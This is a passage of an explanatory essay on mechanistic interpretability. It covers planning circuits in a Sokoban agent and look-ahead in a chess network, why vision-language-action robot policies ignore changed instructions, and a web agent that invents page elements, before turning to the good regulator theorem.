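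Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and trained new probes to read the arrows in each copy. The copies with more readable arrows also gained more from extra time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the time to improve its plan, but many abilities grow together early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

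### Channels and kernels

Probes can mix useful signals with others that are only correlated with them, so Taufeeque and colleagues instead inspected all 96 channels of a DRC by eye. In 20 of them, a high value at a square meant that a box there would move in the one direction that channel represented. Another 10 did the same for the agent's moves, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers call these 59 the *path channels*. Most of the other 37 represented the next action or the positions of objects on the board, or had no clear meaning.

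To test these labels, they wiped what the path channels had stored from the previous update and let the network recompute it from the current picture. The success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. The agent could see the whole board throughout, so the path channels can't have been storing facts about it that were no longer visible. The agent lost unfinished computation, which it had to start again at every update.

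They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits along probe directions. The figure for the agent channels is low partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and those channels have no influence then.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover the period after that. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The later push then moves into a short-term channel.

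Because individual channels have readable meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could look at the weights that connect them. A *kernel* is the small grid of weights with which one channel affects another at neighbouring squares. Some kernels start a path next to each box and each target. Others extend it. If $r(x)$ is the value of a "push right" channel at square $x$ along a row, the extending kernels contribute something like

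$$k\,r(x-1)+k\,r(x+1)$$

to the new value at $x$. The first term carries a path forwards from a box and the second carries it backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn a corner. In effect, the weights contain a small piece of the rules of Sokoban, namely where a box ends up after a push.

The account doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the agent follows. But it did lead to a repair. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the path activity faded with distance. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden states by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks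 they had trained separately.

### Dead ends and rival routes

The extending kernels also undo paths. A wall pushes the path channels at its square to a negative value, and the kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones. If $k = 0.5$, the square to the left of $x$ has a value of 1, and a wall to the right has a value of −2, the two squares contribute $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ to $x$. The path starts to disappear from the blocked end, and a route it had been suppressing can grow instead.

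Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a level where a path growing back from a target goes straight past the correct turning, because the kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning. The path hits a wall, turns, and hits another. Negative values then travel back along the path and weaken it at the turning it missed, and a new path grows from there and joins the one coming from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the old path stayed and the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when part of a path was collapsing next to a negative value. Flipping the sign of that value prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes.

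When two routes are open, the channels for different directions inhibit each other until the stronger one wins. The agent usually ends up with the shorter route, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. Short routes normally win because they connect first. The researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the network, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and the agent took the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two, the agent took the shorter one.

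Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a system produced by training that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They point out that its goal differs slightly from the training reward. The reward penalised every step, but the values in the path channels don't record a route's length.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

An earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), reported something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network also plays well on its own. The researchers asked whether the network looks ahead without the search.

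They used puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking about later moves. Each has one winning line of three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. They patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time, to see which squares affected the network's preference for the right first move. The square where the third move would land mattered far more than most, although no piece was moving there yet. They also found a part of the network that passes information from that square to the square where the first move lands, and cutting this link made the right move less likely. A probe could read the third move from the network's activations. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers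 more than one line of play, though how it does so varies a lot with the position.

Leela's network learned to match the moves that the engine's search favoured, so it could imitate the results of look-ahead, whereas the DRC learned only from its rewards.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that look-ahead doesn't always decide Leela's move. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output favored a different move. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 such puzzles and got much the same results as for the solved ones. They could read the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and cutting the link still made the right first move less likely. In one mate-in-two puzzle,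 it lowered that move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think that late layers favour safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. That supports their explanation, but in a more general set of puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve about a third of those that *no* layer had solved before. So the steering does more than restore solutions that the late layers had suppressed, and it may just make the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles.

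In these puzzles, the information about later moves changes the network's probabilities but not the move it chooses, which makes it harder to say whether the network uses that information. Someone who looked only at the network's choices would have concluded that it hadn't detected the win.

### Reactions that look like plans

A sceptic could accept the Sokoban probe results and still deny that the agent plans. Perhaps the agent has only learned a good reaction to each kind of position, and nothing in the network uses the "plan" that the probes detect.

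The interventions exclude this version, since changing idle states wouldn't redirect the agent. A more careful sceptic could say that each arrow only triggers a reaction when the agent or a box reaches its square. The experiments with short and long routes are mostly compatible with this, but the corridor experiment isn't, because the arrow at the entrance changed what the agent did with the box before the agent stepped onto the marked square. That arrow was only a few squares ahead. For longer distances, the best evidence is the test with the negative values, where changing a value at a wall changed whether the neighbouring part of a path survived, and therefore which route the network settled on.

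Every step in this process is a simple local reaction of one square's numbers to its neighbours' numbers, but a sceptic could say the same of any planner built from simple parts. The process differs from a reflex because the reacting states stand for possible steps, they react before the agent takes any of those steps, and one possible step can rule out another. The mapping between network and algorithm is also about as simple as such mappings get, since most of the path can be read directly from single channels. The worry about causal abstraction, that any algorithm can be found in any network if the mapping is contorted enough, is therefore a small one here.

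It is less clear how well the agent *evaluates* its plans. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. Their evidence for evaluation consists largely of examples. The dead-end mechanism adds some evidence, but rejecting a route because a wall blocks it is a modest kind of evaluation. Nobody has traced in the same detail how the network detects that a box would seal a corridor or that two boxes need the same target. The evidence also doesn't show that the network ever represents the whole board as it would look after several pushes. It has a partial world model, which covers where a push sends a box and where a box can't go.

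### Forecasts or intentions

It's also unclear whether a "right" arrow under a box is a forecast that the box will go right or an intention to push it right. In Sokoban, boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so the two nearly always occur together, and a probe can't tell them apart.

One of Bush and colleagues' experiments favours the view that the network represents intentions rather than forecasts. They gave it levels with boxes and targets but no agent. Nothing in such a level will ever move, so an accurate forecast would be "never" everywhere. The network still represented routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels it later dropped them. These levels were very unlike the ones it was trained on, so the routes could just be bad forecasts. But routes that connect boxes to targets are what we would expect from a process that works out what to do.

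The interventions also suggest that the arrows are more like intentions than forecasts. When the experimenters wrote in a long route, the agent made the arrows true by following them. A forecast can also come true because someone acts on it, but bringing about what it represents is an intention's normal function. On Shea's account, the function that training gave the arrows matters too, and training kept them at least partly because they led to moves that solved levels.

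Training may have given the arrows a second function. The DRC has a critic as well as an actor, and both read the same final states. The critic estimates future reward, which depends on how many steps are left, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the arrows would serve as intentions for the actor and as a forecast for the critic. An experimenter could try to distinguish these functions by training a DRC on a version of the game in which some boxes slide by themselves. If the box channels also marked movements that the agent wasn't going to cause, they would be tracking the future of the boxes and not only the agent's part in it.

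The negative values at walls are easier to interpret. They mark squares where a box can't go, which is a fact about the board regardless of what the agent intends. When the researchers made these values positive, the network planned as if the wall were open, which is a clear, though artificially induced, case of misrepresentation.

### Forward search and acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that there are several forms of agency and that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning can plausibly have a minimal one. He reserves a stronger form for systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures, and he thinks these systems can act for reasons.

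Forward search might make the difference because a consequence the agent predicts can be its reason for acting. For example, an agent might push a box aside because it has worked out that the box would otherwise block the corridor. An agent with a reflex for pushing boxes away from corridors might do the same thing, but the prospect of a blocked corridor would explain only why training produced the reflex.

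The DRC is a borderline case. Its paths grow forwards from boxes, and the kernels that extend them contain some of the game's rules, so it has a sort of model and a sort of search. It also behaves well in the corridor levels when it has enough time, and there the far end of the corridor seems to change its first push. But much of its search runs backwards from the targets. And where two routes are both open, it takes the one that connects first, without comparing where they lead or how long they are. This favors the shorter route, but nothing in the plan represents why.

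I expect Butlin's description to fit the complete Leela engine better than either network on its own, since the engine explicitly works through sequences of moves and their results. For the DRC, the experiments support at most the claim that some of its pushes depend on a later step it has worked out. That is more than the maze agent or the CoinRun agent has shown. It may be enough to say that the DRC makes those pushes for a reason, but not that it weighs its reasons against each other.

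## Robot policies that encode an instruction but do not follow it

When experimenters wrote a new route into the Sokoban agent's network, the agent usually followed it. Robot policies, by contrast, often act as if information weren't there even when a probe can read it from the network almost perfectly. The best-studied example is the name of the object in the robot's instructions.

### From pictures and words to movements

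A VLA usually has two parts, a *backbone* and an *action module*. The backbone is a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. It divides the camera picture into patches and the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes an internal state for each. A process called *attention* then passes information between these states, weighting some more than others, so the state for the word "milk" can reflect what is in the picture. The action module turns the backbone's states into movements and has no other access to the instruction.

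Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe two current VLAs of this kind, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. Their action modules learn by *flow matching*. Training takes a demonstrated movement $x_1$, mixes it with random noise $x_0$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and teaches the network to output the difference $x_1 - x_0$. Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right and the noise happens to be −2 cm. Halfway between them, at $t = 0.5$, the mixture is 1 cm and the correct output is 6. Adding half of that output to the mixture gives the demonstrated 4 cm. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and reaches a movement in several steps like this one. The backbone's states help to determine the direction of every step, which is how a word could send the arm to one object or another.

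The action module of π0.5 reads the picture and the text together in every layer. In GR00T N1.7, the action module's 32 layers alternate between reading from the backbone and exchanging information within the module, and by default only every fourth layer reads the text. OpenVLA, an older VLA, works more like a language model. It outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values.

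A *world-action model* also learns to predict how the scene will change. LingBot-VA, for example, learns to predict future camera images and movements together. FastWAM trains on video prediction but doesn't generate future images when it controls the robot. Learning to predict the results of movements might help such a model represent objects, but it doesn't necessarily help it follow instructions. If a scene always came with the same demonstration in training, the model can predict the video from the picture too, without using the instruction.

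### Naming a different object

Jiang and colleagues tested all four policies that use these newer designs: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm must put a grocery item in a basket. Each task has its own scene with six items, and in training each scene came with the same request every time. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the item named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. The robot could see and reach the new item, and the training data included every item.

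They recorded which item the robot made a committed attempt to reach and whether it completed the task with that item. They also tested the two VLAs on a real robot in six arrangements of six objects.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the newly named item | Completed the task with it | Went for the original item | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
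| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

When given the new instruction, the policies mostly performed the wrong task competently. An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed this, because all four succeeded in at least 98% of trials with the original instructions. Like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, they had learned from data in which two cues always matched. The world-action models were no better at following the new instruction than the VLAs.

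Changing the word seems to have disrupted some of π0.5's movements without redirecting them. With the original instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of trials. With the changed one, it still went for the original item in 86.5% of trials but completed the task with that item in only 69.5%.

### Why the instruction matters in some tasks

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the nouns in the instructions with random ones, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, such as one about a rusty lamp and an eagle. The robot still had to do the original task to succeed. The results differed greatly between LIBERO-Object and another set of ten tasks, LIBERO-Goal:

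| Policy | Object: original | Object: random nouns | Object: unrelated sentence | Goal: original | Goal: random nouns | Goal: unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 97.0% | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% | 97.2% | 61.4% | 12.0% |

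All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove, take place in the same scene, so the starting picture doesn't show which one the robot has to do. The ten tasks are equally likely, so the instruction adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. It adds no information about what to do in LIBERO-Object, where the picture already determines the task. A policy that chose a task at random would succeed in about 10% of LIBERO-Goal trials, which is close to what π0.5 and LingBot-VA achieved when given unrelated sentences.

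The instructions in LIBERO-Object were redundant, so policies could learn to imitate the demonstrations without using them, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have helped. If one in ten demonstrations in the ketchup scene used the milk instead, the instruction would add about 0.47 bits of information about the target object, and a policy that ignored it would get the milk demonstrations wrong.

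The LIBERO-Goal results also show that the policies can act on instructions. Each policy was fine-tuned on several LIBERO task sets together, so the same network uses the instruction to choose among ten tasks in one scene and ignores the named item in others. This ability may be fairly limited, such as ten learned links between sentences and movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* cites earlier tests in which success fell to almost zero when the instruction asked for a task outside the training set.

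Redundant instructions don't explain all of the results, however. When the same paper's researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in 96.0% of LIBERO-Object trials but only 12.0% of LIBERO-Goal trials, as we would expect if it had learned to ignore redundant instructions. But π0.5 fell to 22.0% in LIBERO-Object and 6.0% in LIBERO-Goal. If π0.5 ignored the instruction in LIBERO-Object's grocery scenes, deleting it shouldn't have mattered. An empty instruction is an unfamiliar input, and it may disrupt the network's computation even when the network doesn't need the instruction's meaning.

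A drop in success after someone corrupts the instruction shows that the policy is sensitive to the text, but not that it uses the text's meaning. A small drop can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues replaced only nouns from a list that includes "basket" and "butter" but not "ketchup" or "milk", so some of the LIBERO-Object instructions with random nouns probably still named the right item.

### Testing the explanation

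Jiang and colleagues propose that the policies encode the new target but that this information has too little influence on movement, partly because fine-tuning organised the network's states around scenes. Their behavioural results are causal evidence, because they changed only the instruction. The results establish that the instruction rarely determines which item the robot picks up in these scenes, but the evidence about why is much weaker.

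The strongest internal evidence comes from a layer-by-layer readout. The researchers replayed one successful run of each policy, changed the instruction at each point where the policy planned new movements, and used the policy's own output stage to turn the states of every layer into a provisional movement. They measured how far each movement $\hat a_q$ was from the corresponding movement under the original instruction, $\hat a_{\text{orig}}$:

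$$D_q = \frac{1}{d}\lVert \hat a_q - \hat a_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of values compared. Unrelated sentences generally caused the largest changes, followed by the names of other items in the scene, and then by the names of absent things. The instruction therefore affects the computation of movements inside all four policies.

But $D_q$ measures the size of a change, not its direction. If the robot should now reach for the milk on the left, 1 cm shifts to the left and to the right get the same score. The larger effect of naming a visible item might arise because the policies distinguish present objects from absent ones, or because the names of the visible items were in the training instructions.

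Probes recovered the named item from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with essentially perfect accuracy, before and after fine-tuning. The probes were given the average of the states at the instruction's words, and one of those words named the item, so a probe on the raw text would presumably have done as well. The result shows that the backbone had not erased the name, but it doesn't show that the network had matched the name to an object in the picture or that the information had reached the action module.

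Probes could also identify the scene from the same states with near-perfect accuracy. This is more informative because several scenes contain milk, so the word "milk" alone doesn't identify the scene. The states at the instruction's words must therefore contain information from the picture.

To estimate how much the instruction contributes to movement, the researchers added up the vectors $e_{ij}$ that each position $i$ in the action module receives through attention from each input token $j$, and calculated

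$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij} \rVert}{\sum_{j'} \lVert e_{ij'} \rVert}.$$

For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9% in LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% in RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5 to 23.4% in LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot and about 12% in RoboTwin 2.0.

These shares are a poor guide to influence. An unrelated sentence reduced π0.5's success by about a third in both LIBERO-Object and the standard version of RoboTwin, even though the instruction's share in RoboTwin was only about one-fifteenth as large. Even an instruction that the policy uses need not have a large share, because choosing one of ten tasks takes only 3.3 bits, while the picture has to guide the gripper accurately throughout the movement.

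The attention maps are more suggestive, but Jiang and colleagues give only one example. When they changed "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce" in the instruction, the words for the new target still drew mostly on the part of the picture that showed the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce. The network might have matched the new name to the wrong bottle, misrepresenting where the BBQ sauce was, and then reached for that bottle. Or it might have selected the tomato sauce without using the name, with the attention pattern as a side effect. Redirecting the attention to the BBQ sauce could help distinguish these explanations, because we would expect the arm to reach for the BBQ sauce only if the first is right.

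Finally, the researchers broke the instruction states down into 12 components and measured how much of each one's variation depended on the scene and how much on the named item. They defined the scene's unique contribution as

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{ST} - R^2_T,$$

where $R^2_T$ is the share of the variation that the item explains by itself and $R^2_{ST}$ the share that scene and item explain together. If the item explains 30% and both together explain 80%, the scene's unique contribution is 50%. After fine-tuning, the scene's contribution was larger and the item's smaller for all 12 components, in every layer they analysed from the second onwards.

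This fits their explanation, but fine-tuning also taught the policies to control the robot, so a change that came with fine-tuning didn't necessarily cause the failure. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning another copy on demonstrations that use different items in the same scene. If the copy followed instructions but its states were still organised mainly by scene, that organisation couldn't be the explanation. Jiang and colleagues did not change any internal states, and they acknowledge that their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism.

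Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, make the same criticism of attention maps and probes in general, and propose an experiment on the picture instead. They blur random parts of the picture and score each part by how much blurring it changes the predicted movement. They also calculate how much of the highest-scoring area lies on things that don't matter for the task, such as wall colours and reflections, and report that this predicts how well a policy copes with new conditions. In the sauce example, someone could blur each bottle in turn under both instructions. If the reach only ever changed when the tomato sauce was blurred, we would know that the policy was using that bottle regardless of the instruction, but not which internal state had selected it.

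### States that steer robots

Other researchers have changed the internal states of robot policies, with clear effects on movement. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for single neurons with recognisable meanings. The feed-forward part of each layer produces

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Each $w_i$ makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely and others less likely. The researchers selected groups of neurons that favoured words related to "fast" or "slow", and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm.

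The arm moved 27.73% further on average when the researchers intervened on the "fast" neurons than when they intervened on the "slow" ones. The effect varied a lot with the number of neurons and the strength of the intervention. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain the average difference, because the researchers compared groups under matched settings. They also report successfully steering another VLA on a physical UR5 arm, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations that differed in speed or lifting height but had no labels for these differences.

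These neurons seem to have kept meanings from the backbone's earlier training on text and images, and those meanings affected how the robot moved. This is evidence that the policy uses those meanings, at least while the experimenters hold the neurons at unusual values. But the neurons affect how the robot moves rather than which object it chooses, so the result is compatible with the failures that Jiang and colleagues found.

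*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a more drastic intervention, in which researchers recorded the action module's states while a policy did one task, then wrote them into the same layers at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The simulated arm controlled by π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The researchers conclude that these states hold a movement path tied to fixed coordinates, not a concept of the task that could adapt to the new scene.

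The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers overwrote the last two of the action module's 18 layers. States so close to the output should reproduce the recorded movement in almost any policy, even one that had computed the object's position from the image in earlier layers. Testing whether π0.5 represents the object more flexibly would require intervening before the network has determined a path.

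Injection also made a physical arm do the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another, while the controls always failed. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording, the arm made one grasp and then released at the recorded position in all 50 runs. Sometimes it picked up the wrong block, and sometimes it closed on empty air. A replayed movement would produce this behavior even if no state represented the block, so the behavior is not clear evidence that the policy misrepresented where the block was.

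In another experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the researchers deleted π0.5's instruction but supplied backbone states recorded when it had one. Supplying these states raised success in LIBERO-Goal from 6.0% to 80.0%, compared with 90.0% for the unaltered policy. The paper attributes this to the visual pathway. But all the LIBERO-Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the recorded states must have contained something that distinguished the tasks, either from the instruction itself or from the movements it had already produced. The backbone's states therefore have a large influence on what the robot does when the image doesn't determine the task.

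### One feature at a time

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, made smaller changes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the states of OpenVLA and π0.5, which gave them thousands of features. To find the features that matter for behaviour, they identified key points in the gripper's path and grouped them into recurring events, such as grasping and releasing. They then ranked the features by how closely changes in their activity matched the timing of these events, and switched off the highest-ranked features one at a time.

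An autoencoder never reproduces a network's states perfectly, and for OpenVLA even small errors can be disastrous. Replacing the states of its last layer with the autoencoder's version cut average success from 68.0% to 34.8%. The researchers therefore left the original state $h$ in place and added only the effect of the edit,

$$h' = h + D(z') - D(z),$$

where $z$ lists the feature activations, $z'$ is the edited list and $D$ turns either list back into a network state. The table shows average success for the last layer of OpenVLA and for one middle layer in each part of π0.5.

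| Where the feature was | No edit | One event-related feature off | One random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action module | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity helped to identify features that the policy uses. In π0.5's action module, features chosen only for being very active mattered just as much, so the collapse is weak evidence that the features represent events. In both models, interfering with features chosen for one task also harmed other tasks about as much. We therefore can't conclude that a feature represents grasping because it becomes active during a grasp. It may take part in some computation that most movements need.

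Turning a feature up had a subtler effect. On two bowl-lifting tasks, multiplying one feature in π0.5's action module by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher. Every trial with these settings succeeded. One of the two features came from a random sample rather than the ranking, so the event-based method wasn't needed to find it.

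Jin and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm instructed to approach either red or yellow chips. They varied the layout so that the robot couldn't succeed by replaying a path. Suppressing selected features in the action module's last layer left the gripper further from the chips named in the instruction. This is some evidence that following the instruction depends on those features, but a general disturbance of the arm's movement could have the same effect. An edit that reliably sent the arm to the other colour would be better evidence, but they leave that to future work.

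### What depends on the architecture

Wulff and Cangelosi traced where the instruction affects the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction by using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming absent objects, or deleting it. Then they patched activations between the original and altered runs, one layer at a time, and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movement.

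In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in the early layers and were larger in layers that read from the backbone. In π0.5, they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects in GR00T N1.7, while naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym. The demonstrations came from LIBERO's long tasks, where Jiang and colleagues also found that random nouns did little harm to either VLA. The weak effect of nouns may therefore reflect those tasks more than how the policies process language.

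Because patching every layer exactly is slow, Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients,

$$(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{altered}})^\top \nabla_h M,$$

where $M$ is the error in the predicted movement and $\nabla_h M$ describes how sensitive it is to each part of the state. They then checked the estimates against exact patching in selected layers. The two agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate was large and positive while exact patching gave a negative effect. The claim that π0.5 is especially sensitive to directions therefore needs more support than these estimates provide.

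Their measure also can't distinguish a policy that follows a changed instruction from one that the change disrupts, because it compares every predicted movement with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right plate, a policy that correctly moves right scores badly, and so does one that becomes erratic. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their results show that language influences the policy, but not that the policy uses it correctly.

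One of their findings weakens the scene-based explanation. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction greatly changed the predicted movement but barely changed the overall pattern of similarities among the internal states. A small part of a network's variation can therefore strongly affect its output. Even if the scene accounts for most of the variation in the instruction states, as Jiang and colleagues found, the named item could still control the movement.

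The experiments show fairly consistently that language affects success much more when the image leaves the task open than when it determines the task. The effects of interventions depend more on the policy's design. Injecting recorded states nearly always imposed the recorded path on π0.5, but did so only 57.0% of the time on GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% on SmolVLA, a smaller policy. This measure checks whether the resulting movements are closer to those of the recorded task or the current one, excluding near ties, so a value around 50% means that neither clearly dominated. Switching off a single feature was harmless in one part of π0.5 and disastrous in another. A null result in one policy, or at one site, is therefore weak evidence about other policies.

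### A web agent that invents page elements

A web-browsing agent can fail in a related way by choosing an action that isn't on the list it was given. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on live websites. At each step, the model received a task and a list of possible actions on the current page. When asked to find a particular used car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list instead of clicking a "Shop" link that was. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. These often involved elements that are common on websites and suited the task, such as "Search" or "Explore".

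A linear probe could predict an invented action from the model's internal state before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning that it scores a random invented action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. Steering against the direction learned by a similar probe, just as the model starts to name the element, removed up to 85% of the inventions but turned 7% of the valid actions into inventions. At those rates, 1,000 actions that originally included 326 inventions would include about 96. A corrected action exists on the page, but it may still be the wrong way to do the task.

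So the model's states contained information about whether it was about to invent something, and changing them affected whether it did. This doesn't show that the model represented the element as missing, because the probe may have detected that the model had settled on searching, or that the page was a kind on which it often made mistakes.

The researchers had less success when they looked for the mechanism. Their best edit to particular components, which strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and halved the feed-forward output of three layers, corrected only 8.9% of the inventions. Amplifying a single feed-forward layer could make the model produce an invalid action, but often this was a meaningless string rather than a plausible search box. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text yielded no clearly relevant features.

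Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list led it to invent an element. The source of the information also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier, and it could recover the element's name from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. When the researchers removed the action that the model had correctly chosen, the model invented an element only 38% of the time. In those cases, the agent's later pages and actions also changed, so the researchers could no longer compare the two runs step by step.

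The steering direction depended on the layout of the prompt. Presenting the same actions as a numbered list instead of in a structured data format made the probe much less accurate and steering much less effective. The choice between a real and an invented element doesn't depend on the layout, so the probe must have partly detected the layout, not only the model's mistake.

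## What competent behaviour alone implies about internal models

Several theorems seem to prove that a controller that performs well enough must contain a model of its surroundings. If they do, we could find out whether a controller has a model by testing how well it does its job, without looking inside it, which is slow and often gives results that are hard to interpret. The theorems differ in how much the controller has to be able to do and in what counts as a model.

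### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Engineers had treated making a model as one possible way to design a regulator, and Conant and Ashby wanted to show that it was necessary. They also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

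In their set-up, the state of a system $S$ and the action of a regulator $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, $H(Z)$, as small as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses a thermostat as its standard example. Suppose a heater has three settings, and the room's temperature in degrees depends on the setting and the weather:

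| Setting | Cold day | Mild day | Warm day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Low | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| High | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The best rule is to use "high" on cold days, "low" on mild days and "off" on warm days. This always keeps the room at 20 degrees, so $H(Z) = 0$. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always follows a rule of this kind, a mapping $h: S \to R$ that assigns one action to each state of the system.

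To prove this, we can consider what would happen if the regulator sometimes set the heater to "low" and sometimes to "off" on mild days. The room would be at 20 degrees on some mild days and at 15 on others. The regulator could lower the entropy by more often choosing the setting that leads to the more common temperature, so it can't be optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the alternatives lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

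Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model because the regulator's actions correspond to the system's states. But as the blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out, their "model" is what is called a policy in reinforcement learning. The heater's rule can't be used to predict how warm the room would get if the heater were on "high" on a mild day, so it isn't a world model. The mapping can also be trivial. If the room were so well insulated that the weather made no difference, the simplest optimal regulator could use the same setting every day, and this rule would still count as a model of the weather.

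John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, criticises the title and summary of the original paper on the theorem as misleading. He argues that the theorem only shows that an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on it. The regulator may get the same results without reconstructing anything. In this weak sense, the steam-engine governor models its engine just because each steady speed corresponds to one valve opening. Wentworth also proves a modified theorem, which gives a condition under which an optimal and minimal regulator must construct an internal model.

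### The internal model principle

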